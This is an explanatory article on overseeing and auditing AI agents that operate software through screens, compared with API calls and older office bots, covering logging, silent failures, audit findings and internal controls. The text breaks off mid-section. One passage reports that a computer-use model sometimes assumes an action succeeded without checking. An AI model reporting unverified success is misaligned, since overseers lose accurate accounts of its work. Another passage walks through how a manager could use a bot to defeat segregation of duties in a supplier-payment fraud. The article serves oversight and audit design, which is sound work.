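# Oversight and auditability of AI agents that work through graphical interfaces

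## How does an agent work through a screen, and what does an API offer instead?

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, buttons and text fields through which a person operates software. A GUI agent, also known as a computer-use agent, is an AI model that operates software through the same interface. It receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft offer this capability to developers. In October 2026 GitHub (2026) added it to its Copilot assistant and demonstrated Copilot working through an expense report in a web browser.

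One program can also operate another through an application programming interface (API), a documented set of commands that needs no screen. An agent can use either method. The choice matters for oversight because the two methods leave very different traces, and anyone who checks the work afterwards, such as a manager, an auditor or an unpaid supplier, has to rely mostly on those traces.

### The agent's loop

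The model itself never touches the mouse. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents for the Claude models, a program that the developer supplies sits between the model and the desktop, and the two exchange messages in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the task and the list of actions it may request. Claude's list has 17, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing.
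2. The model asks for a screenshot. The program captures the screen and sends back the image.
3. The model picks an action. A left click consists of the action's name and two numbers, such as 512 and 742, which give a position in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot.
4. The program performs the click and reports back. The model asks for a fresh screenshot, looks at what has changed and returns to step 3, until it replies without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

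The report in step 4 can be as short as "OK". This means only that the program performed the click, and the accounting software may not have accepted anything. OpenAI's equivalent can similarly mislead anyone reading logs. A request for a click arrives with the status "completed" before the click has happened, because the status means only that the model has finished writing the request.

Checking the screen after an action is therefore important, but agents do not always do it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step worked. The test prompt in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) includes a similar instruction, but it also lets the agent send a sequence of actions at once and look only at the end. Claude can likewise click a field, type into it and take a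 screenshot in a single turn. If the program carrying out these actions cannot perform one of them, it should skip the rest. But a click on the wrong field still registers as a success, so the program types the text into whatever field now has the cursor.

A screenshot also leaves out a lot. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) gives the example of the word "Send". The picture shows the word, but usually not whether it belongs to a button that currently works, or what should change when someone presses it. Many applications also expose an accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements intended for screen readers. An entry can give an element's role (button, text field), name and current value, whether it is enabled, and which actions it supports. An agent that reads the tree can ask to press the button named "Send" instead of clicking where it appeared in the last screenshot.

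Liu and colleagues built a software layer that tries the accessibility tree first, then text recognised in the screenshot, then the image alone. With it, the Codex agent finished 55.3% of test tasks in Mac applications with useful trees, up from 45.2%. Where the tree was missing or unreliable, as is typical of custom-drawn canvases and remote desktops, it finished 33.3%, up from 27.8%. The tree therefore helps only where the software's developer has provided a reliable one. It also helps overseers, because it allows log entries that a person can read, such as "Pressed the button named Send".

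### Bots follow a script

Companies automated office work through screens well before AI agents, using robotic process automation (RPA). Plattfaut, Rehse and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic process automation*, define RPA as a technology for developing programs, or bots, that automate rule-based business processes through graphical user interfaces (GUIs). It became widely popular around 2015. They also cite a definition from the IEEE, the engineers' association, which describes a "preconfigured software instance" that follows business rules and a "predefined activity choreography" while people manage the exceptions.

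A bot follows predefined steps, such as opening a particular window, finding a field by its label, pasting in the value from column D and pressing Save. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps during the run from what is on the screen. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) places the two on a continuum, according to how much of the "what" and the "how" of a task stays open until run time. An overseer can read and approve a bot's script before the run, then compare the run with it afterward. An agent's instructions may describe the goal closely and still leave the clicks unknown until they happen.

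Scripted automation and agents overlap in practice. Ali and colleagues, who report on a global bank's assessment of ten agent platforms, say that most of the company deployments they observed fixed the order of the steps in advance and left the model to fill in some of them. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate interfaces by writing short programs, with loops and conditions, instead of requesting clicks one by one. This gives the overseer a script to read, but the model writes it only shortly before it runs.

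### What an API call carries that a click does not

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the GUI as a tradeoff in which the agent gains reach but loses structure. The meaning of a click can change depending on which window has focus, how long a page takes to load, or whether a notification appears at the wrong moment. Much more of an API call's meaning is contained in the call itself. Payments are a good example because public specifications show what a payment call can contain.

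*RFC 9396*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard on how programs request permission, includes a sample credit transfer with a named field for each item: the amount (123.50 euros), the payee ("Merchant A"), the payee's account number and a payment reference. The corresponding click on a "Pay" button contains two pixel coordinates.

**Limited permission.** The program in that sample asks for permission to make one payment, and the permission need not extend to anything else in the account. Another example in IETF's *RFC 9396* lists starting a payment, checking its status and cancelling it as separate actions. An agent working through a screen can normally do whatever its login allows. According to Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*, the agent may operate any website or application by default. An administrator can narrow this to a list of whole sites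 and programs, but the list can't limit the agent to a single invoice.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. Even a single click on "OK" can carry the full authority of the account behind it. Developers can build finer limits. One of OpenAI's sample programs allows a click only if it falls inside one particular control, and checks the control's position again just before clicking in case the page has moved. The program can do this because it reads the structure of the page; coordinates alone would not identify what was being clicked.

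In the IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remedia* (August 2026), a payment server refuses a request with the code "insufficient_authorization" and a sentence of explanation. Any program can record this response and act on it. On a screen, a refusal may appear as red text, a greyed-out button, or a page that doesn't change, and the agent has to notice it. Claude's tool has an error flag, but it covers actions that failed to run, such as a click outside the display.

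The data in the same draft include a creation time and an authorization reference, so someone can later match the request to the server's records. Websites often show a similar transaction number on a confirmation page, but it is lost at the next click unless someone saves it. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes an insurance-claims agent that files through an insurer's web portal and then saves the confirmation as a file. This is good practice, but the developer has to build it in.

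API endpoints are easy to version and test, as *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) observes, while screen layouts change unexpectedly. Anthropic's computer-use tool is an example, since it is itself reached through an API. The current version has a date in its name (1 August 2026), the documentation lists which models accept earlier versions and which models Anthropic has retired, and a request that still contains a withdrawn setting returns an error. Few websites give visitors similar information about versions and changes. Microsoft says its agent adapts when buttons or screens change, which is a real advantage over a scripted bot. However, a run in which the agent had to improvise may look the same in the list of results as a run in which nothing had changed.

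Working through a screen also has some advantages. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) points out that a user can watch an agent click, whereas API calls happen out of sight. Chen and colleagues note that API calls, though often easier to audit, tend to carry more direct authority, so a single mistaken call can do more harm than a single mistaken click.

### Why anyone uses the screen

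Often an agent has to work through the screen because the software has no API it can use. GitHub presents Copilot's new ability to work through a screen as a way to use old software and programs that have only a GUI. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) mentions third-party dashboards, administration panels and work that is mostly filling in forms. A company that sends its invoices through a customer's web portal cannot add an API to that portal.

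Cost is the other reason to work through the screen. Plattfaut and colleagues report from a panel of RPA practitioners that automation through APIs usually costs more than RPA and needs IT specialists, while office staff without that training can build an RPA bot themselves. The panel thought RPA most valuable where no other automation is available or affordable, but said companies do not always limit it to those cases. GUI agents require even less technical skill, since the user describes the task in ordinary language. In Microsoft's sample instructions for invoice processing, the agent is to open an invoice, copy its data into a web form and submit the form, "no confirmation needed".

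### One payment, two ways

Suppose an agent works in accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers. Northgate Paper, a supplier, emails to say it has changed banks. The agent has to replace the bank details on file and then release payment of invoice 7731, for 18,400 euros. The example is invented, but the task is ordinary. It is also dangerous, because anyone who can get a company to change a supplier's bank details and then pay an invoice can have the money sent to their own account.

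Through an API, the log might look like this. The payment's fields follow the sample in the IETF standard.

```
change_supplier_account
   supplier      2208, Northgate Paper
   old account   DE75 5121 0800 1245 1261 99
   new account   DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03
   result        accepted, change C-5519, 10:02:14

initiate_payment
   amount        EUR 18,400.00
   creditor      Northgate Paper
   account       DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03
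   reference     invoice 7731
   result        accepted, payment P-90417, 10:02:31
```

Through the screen, the same task becomes a string of small movements. Anthropic's sample code for logging records each action with its parameters and its result, and the result of a click is the text "clicked at" followed by the coordinates:

```
 1  left_click     188, 240       clicked at (188, 240)
 2  type           Northgate      typed: Northgate
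 3  left_click     412, 305       clicked at (412, 305)
 4  triple_click   655, 418       clicked at (655, 418)
 5  type           DE02 1001...   typed: DE02 1001...
 6  left_click     902, 688       clicked at (902, 688)
 7  left_click     188, 282       clicked at (188, 282)
 8  left_click     371, 344       clicked at (371, 344)
 9  left_click     902, 688       clicked at (902, 688)
10  screenshot                    (image)
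```

Lines 6 and 9 are identical, but the action recorded in line 6 saves the new bank details and the one in line 9 sends 18,400 euros. Line 8 records the click that selects the invoice. If another invoice had arrived at the top of the list between the agent's last look and its click, the agent would have selected the wrong one, and line 8 would be the same.

| What an overseer wants to know | API log | Click log alone | Click log with screenshots |
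|---|---|---|---|
| Whose bank details changed? | Supplier's number and name | "Northgate", typed into some field | Yes, if an image shows the supplier's page |
| What was the old account? | Yes, in this example | No | Only if an image predates line 5 |
| How much went out, and to whom? | Yes | No | Yes, if an image shows the payment page |
| Did the system accept it? | Yes, with a payment number | No | Yes, if the last image shows the confirmation |
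| What could the agent have done besides? | The permission sets the limit | Whatever the login allows | Whatever the login allows |

Much of the right-hand column is conditional. The agent in this run took a single screenshot at the end, so its overseer may have the confirmation page but has no picture of the old account number. None of the columns shows whether the email really came from Northgate Paper, and a call can be equally well-formed whether it pays the supplier or a fraudster.

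People overseeing the agent in this job need three things. The first is a record from which somebody who was not there can tell that line 6 changed an account and line 9 paid an invoice. The second is a way to undo what the agent did. Anyone who kept the old account number can type it in again, but no button in the accounting software is certain to bring back 18,400 euros once the bank has sent them. The third is valid permission, which means that someone entitled to do so allowed this agent to make this change and this payment, beyond giving it a login that could do both.

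## How did office bots fail, and what did it cost to keep them running?

Office bots were not reliable, even though an overseer can read a bot's script before it runs, which nobody can do with an agent's clicks. The script does not change when the screens it relies on do, so somebody has to keep updating it.

### How a bot breaks

Suppose a bot copies supplier invoices from a spreadsheet into accounting software. Its script might look like this:

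```
for each row in the spreadsheet
   press   button labelled "New invoice"
   find    field labelled "Invoice number"      type the value under "Invoice no."
   find    field labelled "Amount"              type the value under "Total"
   find    field labelled "Payment reference"   type the value under "Pay ref"
   press   button labelled "Save"
```

The phrases with "labelled" are selectors, the rules by which the bot finds a button or field. A selector can also use a position on the screen or an internal name that users never see. When an update renames "Save" to "Save and close", the selector for "Save" matches nothing and the bot stops with an error. A pop-up about planned maintenance can also stop the bot by covering the form. If the software starts asking for a code from the user's phone, the bot can't log in.

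Stephan Blasilli, who leads business transformation at a renewable energy company, told The Enterprisers Project that people often build bots by mapping the layout of a screen because it is easy, but that these bots have trouble finding the right field once the layout changes. Searching for the field's label is more reliable, but it fails when a new release changes the label. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on AI agents for desktop software, gives reordered buttons and relabelled menus as examples of minor updates that can break a script.

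The change often comes from outside the organisation. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) warns in its guidebook on RPA for local governments, *自治体におけるRPA導入ガイドブック* (2025), that outside websites and services frequently change without notice. It also notes that a bot on a shared computer may fail because the person logged in uses different settings.

When a bot stops, staff can at least tell that something is wrong. They can check the log to see how far it got, then repair the script or enter the remaining invoices by hand.

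### Errors that raise no alarm

Suppose someone in purchasing renames the spreadsheet column "Pay ref" to "Payment ref". Some scripts would stop, but others treat a missing column as an empty value, so the bot types nothing into the payment reference field and presses Save. If the accounting software treats the reference as optional, it accepts the invoice. This happens on every row, and the run ends as a success. This is a silent failure, an error that raises no alarm because every step appeared to succeed. Selectors based on position can cause worse errors, because if an update swaps two fields, the bot enters real values in the wrong places.

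A bot can complete every step and still return wrong results, even when nothing on the screen has changed. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Brazil with a bot built to fetch mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal. Every login succeeded, and the bot found every registered patient and downloaded every report it should have, so a dashboard that counted completed steps would have shown a perfect run. But its accuracy was 98.90%, because it also downloaded some documents it should have left alone. The portal held duplicates and letters with names very similar to those of the reports.

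The Japanese ministry points out that a bot processes large volumes quickly, so a malfunction can do a great deal of damage. A bot that keeps running in unusual conditions may update records in unintended ways, and restoring them can disrupt the office's normal work. The ministry therefore advises starting with a limited set of cases. Yet its sample requirements for buying RPA software include the ability to keep running despite errors. This prevents one odd application from holding up hundreds of ordinary ones, but it can also hide a failure that staff would have noticed if the bot had stopped. The ministry says the bot should either stop and wait for a person or skip the case and leave it for staff to examine later.

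Checking every result by eye would catch many silent failures, but it would also use up much of the time the bot saves. The ministry considers it excessive once a bot runs stably, arguing that a bot follows its script exactly and goes wrong only in exceptional situations or after a change in the software. That is reasonable, but staff may not know the software has changed. A quicker check is to compare one set of data with another, which a bot can also do. In the invoice example, somebody could compare the payment references in the spreadsheet with those in the accounting software. But if the comparison also looked for the old column name, "Pay ref", it would find blanks on both sides and report a match.

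The AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020) is a first-hand account of a more expensive failure. In early 2018, an unnamed Australian telecommunications company routed all its network incidents through a new program. The program ran a series of checks, then fixed the fault remotely, ordered a technician's visit or passed the case to a person. Within a few weeks, the company realised that the program was ordering far too many visits. It had no rules for some incidents that only an experienced operator could understand, but it could still issue valid work orders for them.

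The company then found that it could not switch the program off, because every incident passed through it and the staff who used to handle incidents had already gone. Repairs took more than a year while the program kept running, at an alleged cost of about $11 million. This is one person's account, and it is unclear whether the program worked through screens, so the case is weak evidence of how often RPA fails. It is more useful as a warning that switching off a bot helps only if somebody can take over its work.

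### What the repairs cost

A bot is cheap to run while the interface it uses stays the same. Schulz and colleagues ran theirs on a stable portal, in two rounds a week apart, and put the cost at 3 US cents per report. That figure includes computing infrastructure but not developers' time. The larger expense usually comes later, when someone has to work out why the bot stopped and rewrite part of it.

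It is hard to say how large the maintenance burden was. Mika Vainio-Mattila, co-founder of the RPA services firm Digital Workforce, told The Enterprisers Project that bots by nature need more maintenance than traditional IT, but his firm sells bot maintenance and so has an interest in that view. *Robotic Process Automation – A Systematic Literature Review and Assessment Framework* (Wewerka and Reichert, 2020) covers papers that disagree. One describes RPA as cheap to introduce but potentially costly and tedious to maintain, while others call bots flexible and easy to modify. The review also found that publications seldom mention RPA's negative effects or limitations, so the literature probably makes maintenance look easier than it is.

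*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) goes further, stating that organisations very often spend more time on maintenance than on automating other processes, and cites two publications from 2021. The paper proposes finding the bots that need attention by applying statistical process control, a technique from manufacturing, to the time each bot takes per case. In this technique, an inspector records a measurement over time, works out its normal range and investigates when a value falls outside it. If a bot that normally takes 40 seconds per invoice starts taking 90, it may be waiting for something that no longer appears on the page; if it takes only 15, it may be skipping a step.

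This method requires no knowledge of what the bot does, so one person could monitor hundreds of bots. It would probably miss the blank payment references, though, because leaving the field blank is only slightly faster than typing a reference.

The Japanese guidebook gives better spending figures, from a national survey. At the end of 2024, 45 of Japan's 47 prefectures, all 20 of its designated cities (large cities with special powers) and 742 other municipalities used RPA. About 24% of the local governments that reported introduction costs had paid nothing. Of those that reported running costs, only 7% paid nothing, and about 40% paid 2.5 million yen or more a year. According to the ministry, a vendor's standard support usually does not cover bots that break when the business software changes. Local governments have to pay extra for that help or rely on their own staff.

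Supervising a bot also adds to its cost. One local government used a bot for part of its yearly review of child-rearing allowances and medical subsidies for single parents. Each case took about two minutes because the bot had to go through many screens and then print a certificate, so 20,000 cases would take about 667 hours. The bot could have met the deadline by running overnight, but the local government wanted staff in the building in case of an error, so it had to add RPA capacity.

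Some local governments gave up on a bot altogether, and the ministry describes three ways this happened:

- The main business system acquired the function that the bot had provided, so the bot became unnecessary within a few years and had not been worth its cost.
- The rules governing the work changed so often that nobody could update the script in time.
- The employee who ran the bot moved to another post, and the successor either did not take it over or could not maintain it.

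In the first of these cases, the bot may have worked perfectly. Only the second is about changing a script too slowly. The third is a staffing problem that results in bots nobody looks after any more, which Japanese offices call "stray robots" (野良ロボット). The ministry doubts that stray robots will become widespread in local government but still treats them as a security risk.

### What people who worked with bots reported

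Interview studies give a fuller picture of these problems, though their samples are too small to show how common each one is. Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, interviewed professionals from various companies about the use of RPA in accounting. They identified five challenges:

- Companies use RPA as a quick fix instead of repairing the underlying system.
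- Bots can create serious control and security problems.
- Companies misunderstand and understate the true cost.
- Governance is complicated.
- Employees can lose their knowledge of the process.

The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* lists maintenance and security among the understated costs. It attributes the control problems to how easily people can set up a bot without adequate oversight, and describes governance as a balance between central control and letting departments innovate. Researchers have since proposed control frameworks to address these risks.

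For *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation implementation*, Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024) approached about 20 consultants and interviewed six of them in July and August 2021, for a little over five hours in total. The six had worked on robotic process automation (RPA) projects for an average of 3.9 years. From these interviews, the researchers derived five groups of challenges: process-related, technical, resource-related, psychological and coordinative.

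The technical problems support the account of breakage above. One consultant said that when source data keep changing, the constant adjustments to the bot are "extremely time consuming and can ruin the business case". Another said that every change to the user interface means correcting the bot's code, whereas a direct connection between systems stays the same. The process-related problems start earlier. Companies rarely have a written description of how the work is done, and they sometimes discover during development that the procedure they are automating makes no sense.

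To the researchers' surprise, none of the six consultants mentioned that automation through screens is technically a second-best solution. Eulerich and colleagues' interviewees made a similar complaint when they called RPA a quick fix. The difference may be due to who was interviewed. Consultants who implement RPA see many companies, but usually only after those companies have decided to use it.

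### Staff who no longer know the work

Loss of process knowledge, the last challenge Eulerich and colleagues describe, matters most when a bot fails. Someone has to notice that a result is wrong and do the work by hand until the bot runs again. People who haven't done the work for years may be unable to do either.

*What Do You See in Your Bot?* (Oshri and Plugge, 2021) examines office bots at KAS Bank in Amsterdam, drawing on interviews with 15 people there, from programmers and process experts to an audit manager. The bank had automated 20 financial processes with five bots. In an early trial, a bot flagged 20% of transactions as exceptions, often because of poor data such as letters in a field meant for numbers. At the planned volume of 2,000 transactions a week, people would have to handle 400 of them.

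Bots should fail by flagging an exception, because then somebody finds out. But handling these exceptions changed the job of employees who used to enter all the data for a transaction and judge its quality as they went. Now they received a list of items the bot had rejected and had to repair each one, knowing little about where the data came from. Some employees redesigned the process so that the same exceptions would not recur. Others found the work discouraging and looked for different jobs.

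Even before automation, many of the bank's employees knew only their own steps, and the development team struggled to piece together the whole process from their descriptions. The bots added to the problem by making it harder to tell who was responsible for what. The bank responded by hanging workflow charts in the offices and appointing "process champions", who taught colleagues how to handle exceptions and reviewed the bots' work every two months.

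Mirispelakotuwa's doctoral research, *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss*, divides what employees can lose into knowledge of the order of activities, knowledge of the circumstances that affect them, and practical experience of doing the work. Mirispelakotuwa conducted seven interviews with RPA experts, then a case study at a global clothing manufacturer. The experts confirmed that employees lose process knowledge, but the research also found that employees keep parts of it. How much they lose seems to depend on how much of the process the bots take over and what role remains for people.

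The Japanese ministry recommends documenting how to do each bot's work by hand, because after years of automation and staff transfers there may be nobody left who remembers. A manual can preserve the order of steps reasonably well, which would help when a bot stops. It would help less with silent failures, which somebody has to suspect first, because it is less likely to preserve the experience that lets a clerk notice an odd invoice.

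### How many RPA projects fail?

Articles about RPA often state that 30 to 50% of projects fail. The figure comes from EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure advertising the consultancy's help with this problem. EY reported having "seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail", but did not say how many projects it had seen or what it counted as failure. It explained that companies often called it in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so the projects it saw probably failed more often than most.

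The figure also has little to do with bots breaking. EY wrote that the failures were not a reflection of the technology, and most of the ten common causes it lists are management problems, such as starting without a business case, choosing an overly complex process or giving staff too little training.

Later sources repeated the number without its qualifications. EY's own *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) presents the range as the finding of "an EY study". Kraus and colleagues write that around 50% of RPA projects fail, citing two papers by Herm and colleagues. Elsewhere, Kraus and colleagues describe the later of these papers as a framework for implementing RPA. A reader who sees the number in a journal could easily take it for a measurement, but the 2016 brochure supports only the claim that one large consultancy had seen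 many first projects go badly.

Horses for Sources' *With 44% dissatisfaction, it's time to get real about the struggles* reports that 56% of the 355 operations leaders surveyed described their experience with process automation and robotics as positive, slightly below the 58% of two years earlier. The 44% in the title is everyone who did not report a positive experience. This figure cannot confirm EY's, because an unenthusiastic customer does not necessarily have a failed project.

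The same questions apply to claims about how many companies have a bot break every week. If a survey counts both a one-minute pause and a corrupted ledger as breakages, its percentage is of little use for planning maintenance. The percentage also depends heavily on how many bots each company has. A company with 200 bots could see a breakage about every week even if each bot broke once in four years.

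### The savings GSA could not prove

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, is one of very few organisations that have had an outsider check whether their bots were worthwhile. GSA stated in its financial report for 2020 that more than 70 bots freed over 240,000 working hours a year. James Gregory, the program's manager, gave a matching figure in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*, where he counted 75 automations averaging about 3,400 hours each. GSA's goal was 2,000 hours per bot, roughly one employee's working year, so the claimed total equalled the work of about 120 people.

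In November 2023, GSA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, called the claimed 240,000 hours of savings "inaccurate and unreliable". GSA had not checked the actual savings with the employees who used the bots. It also did not track what the bots cost, so it could not tell whether they saved money.

The formula that the Japanese ministry gives local governments shows how much was missing:

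*net saving = (hours before − hours after) × hourly labour cost − cost of the bot*

The "hours after" should include preparing files for the bot and checking its results. GSA had not verified the hours and had no record of the cost, so the audit cast doubt on every part of the calculation except the hourly labour cost. The bots may have saved a great deal of time, but GSA had no evidence to show whether they did.

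Other public bodies may be in a similar position. In the Japanese survey, 198 local governments had set a performance target for RPA and 595 had not. Among those with targets, about 60% counted the tasks they had automated and only about 30% counted the hours saved. The count of automated tasks rises with each new bot, even if the bot takes more time to maintain than it saves.

The inspector general recommended that GSA evaluate its bots' performance with measures an auditor could check, and track the development cost of each one. In June 2026, the office's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action on both recommendations, based on meetings with management, a review of documents and limited testing. The office did not publish a new figure for the hours saved. A separate audit, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic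 Process Automation Program* (2024), dealt with security.

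## What did auditors demand of bots, and what did they find?

An organisation that cannot show that the payments its bots enter are correct, and that someone authorised them, has a more serious problem than one that does not know how many hours its bots save. Auditors have set out in some detail what they expect of bots, and they have published their findings at a few US agencies.

### Why a bot falls under internal control

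An internal control is a rule or check that an organisation uses to prevent or detect errors and fraud. In accounts payable, for instance, someone compares each invoice with the purchase order before the company pays. Companies listed in the United States must have controls over their financial reporting. These should give reasonable assurance that the accounts record transactions properly, that the company pays out money only as management has authorised, and that it would prevent or promptly detect unauthorised use of its assets.

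All of this applies whether a person or a bot does the typing. A fault in a bot's script can misstate the accounts just as a clerk's carelessness can, and it may do so on every row. The PCAOB is the US regulator of company auditors, and its standard for examining these controls, *AS 2201*, ties the amount of audit attention to the risk of a serious weakness. A bot that sends reminder emails may therefore get little attention, while one that pays suppliers should get a lot.

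A bot can also take over the control itself, such as comparing invoices with purchase orders. In *Building Bot Boundaries*, Struthers-Kennedy and Poulikakos of the consultancy Protiviti warn that companies often merge several activities into one automated process and only later discover that this changed the design of an existing control. For example, a clerk comparing an invoice with an order might also have queried an unfamiliar supplier, but a script that only compares the amounts will not. Struthers-Kennedy and Poulikakos therefore recommend documenting a bot down to the keystroke, including how it handles exceptions, so that auditors can compare its actions with what a person used to do.

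In one respect a bot is easier to audit than a clerk. A clerk who handled 40 invoices correctly may have mishandled the next one, but a bot applies the same script to every ordinary invoice, so an auditor can learn about thousands of them from one careful test. This works only if nobody altered the script and the screens stayed the same during the rest of the year. Auditors therefore spend much of their effort on IT general controls, the safeguards over who can log in as the bot, who can change it and who watches it run. The PCAOB has amended its standards to emphasise controls over information technology. According to the Federal Register (2024), the amendments cover fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which for most companies means the 2026 accounts.

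Many bots are first built outside these controls. *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, a 2024 accounting paper, notes that automation projects often sit within individual business units, which can cause friction with the company's other technology and its internal controls. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, lists generic usernames, shared bot passwords and needlessly broad access as the most common pitfalls. Struthers-Kennedy and Poulikakos add that it is not uncommon for companies to leave a bot's default login details in place. These are practitioners' impressions, unsupported by counts, but the public audits described below found similar problems.

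### COSO's fourteen requirements

The main US framework for internal control comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint initiative of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The framework has 17 principles, which apply to any kind of work. Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation*, a paper that COSO commissioned, apply it to bots through fourteen requirements in four areas:

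| Area | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Deciding to use a bot | Check whether existing software could automate the process |
| | Check whether an existing bot could do it |
| | Make bots comply with existing IT rules and standards |
| | Make sure developers are competent and follow the policies |
| | Identify the bots that matter to internal control |
| Access | Restrict access to the bot's code according to people's jobs |
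| | Apply password and cybersecurity policies |
| Changes | Keep an accurate inventory of all unattended bots |
| | Set up a formal process for changing bots |
| | Restrict who can release a changed bot into live use |
| Operations | Configure and monitor the servers that run bots |
| | Have a process for handling incidents |
| | Monitor and log deviations from the bots' schedule |
| | Document and carry out backup and recovery |

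Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024) introduced the list in *Development of a framework of key internal control and governance principles*. They presented it to 84 professionals, including internal and external auditors, and then interviewed and surveyed them. The feedback was favourable, which shows that practitioners find the list useful but not that bots governed this way make fewer errors.

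**Inventory.** An inventory of unattended bots, which run without a person starting and watching them, should give each bot's purpose, location, version and the people responsible for it. Staff should regularly compare it with the bots actually in use. This comparison matters more than the list itself, because a bot that nobody looks after any more may well still be listed under an employee who has moved to another department.

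**Change management.** If the accounts department wants its invoice bot to enter the due date as well, the process in the COSO paper requires a written request that describes the change, the reason for it, its expected effect and the risks. A designated team decides whether to go ahead. After the developer changes the script, tests must show that the new function works and that the bot is still compatible with other systems. Someone reviews the results and updates the bot's documentation. An auditor can then find out who requested, tested and approved the version that ran on a particular day.

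This process begins when somebody wants to change the bot, so it misses changes to the screens and spreadsheets that the bot relies on. Deloitte advises companies to extend change management to track how system upgrades, new service providers, and changes to workflows or schedules affect their bots. The person in purchasing who wanted to rename the column "Pay ref" would then have to find out which bots read it. A company with a good inventory of its bots can do this internally, but that doesn't help when a bot uses a customer's web portal, because the portal's owner may not know that the bot exists.

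**Restricted release** is the rule that the people who develop and test a change should not be able to put it into live use. Without it, a developer could make a payment bot send money to a private account for one night and restore the old script in the morning. The rule forces the developer to find an accomplice or get the altered script past whoever releases it.

**Deviation logs.** A monitoring system compares each run with the schedule. It records when the bot started and stopped, whether the run succeeded and what errors occurred, and it alerts someone if, for instance, a run exceeds its allotted time by a set percentage. If the invoice bot normally runs for 20 minutes at six in the evening, a run at three in the morning should attract attention. Comparing runs with the schedule does not reveal that a bot left every payment reference blank if it started and finished on time. To catch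 that, an organisation needs the regular functional and integrity tests that the COSO paper recommends separately.

**Retraceable activity.** The COSO paper's most demanding instruction appears outside its fourteen requirements, in a box headed "Audit Trail for Bots". There, Eulerich and colleagues tell organisations to ensure that everything an unattended bot does is retraceable and that an internal audit can reproduce it. An audit trail is a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and with what result. To reproduce a run, the auditor also needs the version of the script that ran and the data it read, which an organisation loses if it overwrites its old scripts and spreadsheets. With that script and data, the auditor can work out what the bot should have typed and compare it with what the accounting software now holds.

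### How a bot can defeat segregation of duties

The restriction on releasing changes is a form of segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or account may both start and approve a sensitive transaction. Accounting software can enforce this rule by blocking an account from approving a payment it entered, but a bot can defeat the check without breaking any rule in the software.

In the earlier example of the payment to Northgate Paper, before automation, an employee called Okafor enters suppliers' bank details and payments, and a manager called Keller approves them. Keller's account cannot enter anything. The company then builds a bot that reads bank changes and due invoices from a spreadsheet and enters them in Okafor's place. The bot has its own login, AP-BOT, which can enter payments but not approve them. Keller may also start the bot, so that payments are not delayed when Okafor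 is away.

One evening Keller opens the spreadsheet, puts a private account number next to Northgate Paper, starts the bot and approves the result:

```
Accounting software
   17:43:05   supplier 2208, account changed       by AP-BOT
   17:43:40   payment EUR 18,400.00 entered        by AP-BOT
   17:51:30   payment EUR 18,400.00 approved       by M. Keller

Bot software
   17:42:10   bot started                          by M. Keller
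```

The accounting software accepts the payment because the two steps were carried out under different accounts. Only the bot software's log shows that Keller was behind both, and an auditor who examines the payment in the accounting software may never look there. Struthers-Kennedy and Poulikakos describe conflicts of this kind as arising from the combination of what a person may do, what the bot may do and who may start the bot.

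The usual search for conflicting permissions would probably miss it. City of College Station's *Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access* (2024), an audit of the city's business software, found that 128 users and 44 roles had at least one combination of rights that ISACA's standards treat as a conflict. Those conflicts were in people's accounts, so conflicting rights can accumulate without bots. But an auditor could find them by checking one account or role at a time, and Keller's account and AP-BOT's would each pass that check.

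The simplest remedy is to stop anyone who approves payments from starting the bot or editing its spreadsheet. Alternatively, a bot that a person starts and watches can work under that person's login. If Keller started the bot, the accounting software would then reject its entries, because Keller's account cannot make entries. But when Okafor starts the bot, the log no longer distinguishes Okafor's typing from the bot's. ISACA recommends giving every bot unique login details so that its activity is easy to track. A bot that runs overnight has no user whose login it can use, so it needs its own account, and somebody then has to control who can feed it data.

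The company could also make things much worse by building, for convenience, a single bot that changes bank details, enters payments and approves them. No second person would then be involved unless the company added one.

### What GSA wrote down and did not do

The COSO paper ends with checklists, which include the question of whether staff regularly review the logs for anomalies. A manager might answer yes because a policy requires these reviews. Auditors therefore check whether a control would work if people followed it and, separately, whether people do follow it.

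GSA, the US agency whose auditors had already rejected its claimed savings, had a detailed security policy for its bots. It was well placed to know what such a policy should contain, because in 2019 it had set up the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network that advises US agencies on bots and now has more than 1,400 members. A guide the network published in 2020 recommends a robust system for monitoring bots.

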